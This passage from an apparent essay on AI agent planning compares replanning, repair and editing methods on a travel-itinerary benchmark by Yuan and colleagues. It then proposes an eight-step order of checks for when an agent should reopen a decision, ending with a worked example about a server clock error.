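Tewari compares his predictions with a benchmark from *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Each case starts with an accepted itinerary in which a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. In 500 cases one thing goes wrong, and 125 of these have no solution, so the correct response is to report that. In another 200 cases, two or three things go wrong at once, and all have a solution.

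The first of the three methods, LLM-Z3, replans. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a solver builds a new itinerary without trying to stay close to the old one. The second, IPyHOPPER, repairs the plan without a language model. It divides the trip into tasks and subtasks, replaces the smallest part that contains the fault, and moves up to a larger part if that fails. In the third, adapted from a system called iTIMO, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the itinerary. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash for the two methods that use a language model. Changes and the share of the plan kept are averages over successful repairs.

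| Method | Success, one fault | Changes | Plan kept | Success, two or three faults | Changes | Plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Z3 (replan) | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER (repair) | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| iTIMO adapter (edit) | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

With one fault, replanning and repair were equally successful, but replanning changed more than six times as much of the itinerary. With replanning, a traveller who had booked everything would have to rebook about a third of the trip because of one cancelled flight. The solver wasn't told to preserve the old itinerary, so these figures don't show how much would change if it were.

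Editing with a language model kept the plan stable but failed more often, especially with several faults. It also used the most tokens, about 67,600 per case with several faults compared with 1,600 for LLM-Z3, so a small edit can still take many tokens. Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also differ in feedback, available options and limits on attempts. The comparison therefore can't show that editing itself is worse. It is also weak evidence about language models that write whole plans themselves, because in LLM-Z3 the solver does the planning.

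Tewari cites LLM-Z3's 93% and IPyHOPPER's 89% as an example of his threshold, with replanning doing better when the damage is deep, but the evidence for this is weak. Both methods solved 167 of the 200 cases, LLM-Z3 alone solved 19 and IPyHOPPER alone solved 11. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. LLM-Z3 did worse than IPyHOPPER with the two other language models that Yuan and colleagues tested. Tewari describes the match as qualitative and did not fit his model to the data.

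Repair, replanning or both solved 197 of the 200 harder cases, so a scaffold that tried repair first and replanned only if no valid repair appeared could have solved 98.5% of them, with an average of about 2.8 changes. Replanning alone solved 93%, with an average of 9.1 changes. The combination would have correctly handled 498 of the 500 cases with one fault. The scaffold would need a time limit on repair, because IPyHOPPER usually finished in about two seconds but reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 harder cases.

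This calculation assumes that the scaffold can check whether a repair is valid. The benchmark has exact rules for that, covering budgets, opening times and connections. A software project has only its tests, so a bad repair might pass them, and the scaffold would then never try replanning.

### An order of checks for reopening a decision

These results suggest starting with checks that take little effort and replanning late. Nobody has tested the following order as a whole, but each step has some support from the evidence or arguments above.

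1. **Is there new information?** The scaffold compares the current files, test results and user requests with those in the decision log. A different opinion about the same facts doesn't count. If nothing is new, the decision stands.
2. **Did the plan predict it?** A test that should fail until the last edit is no evidence against the plan. The agent has to write down such expected failures when it makes the plan.
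3. **Is the information correct and current?** The agent reruns the test or rereads the file. Until it has the answer, the scaffold holds back actions that are hard to undo, such as changing a live database.
4. **Does it affect a reason for the decision?** The agent must name the recorded fact, assumption or reopening condition that no longer holds. If it can't, it deals with the problem as a new item and keeps the plan.
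5. **What depends on it?** The scaffold lists the affected steps and marks the false entry as superseded wherever it appears. Otherwise a new plan may inherit the old mistake.
6. **Can a repair fix it?** The agent changes only the affected steps, within a fixed limit on time or attempts, and then runs the full set of checks.
7. **Is a new plan worth it?** The agent replans if the repair fails, if most of the remaining plan is affected or if the plan has already needed several repairs. If a working repair exists, the new plan should beat it by a clear margin, counting the work still to do and any work to undo.
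8. **Should a person decide?** The agent asks if no plan passes the checks, if the user made the original decision or if other people rely on the parts that would change.

A new option found while work is in progress can also count as new information, if the log doesn't already list it as rejected. It then goes straight to the comparison in step 7. After two of its five edits, the save fix needs three more. Switching to the display fix would take seven, two to undo the earlier work and five to make the fix, so its advantage would have to outweigh the effort of four extra edits.

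The failing e-mail test passes the first check because it is new, but fails the second because the plan predicted it, so the agent goes on to the third edit. If the appointments are still two hours late after all five edits, which the plan did not predict, the agent reruns the test, compares the server clock with a reliable one and finds that the server clock is two hours fast. This contradicts the assumption behind all five edits, that the program converts times twice. Changing a single edit cannot help, so the agent undoes all five and writes a new plan to correct the clock. If it has no permission to change the clock, it reports both readings to the user and asks for the correction.
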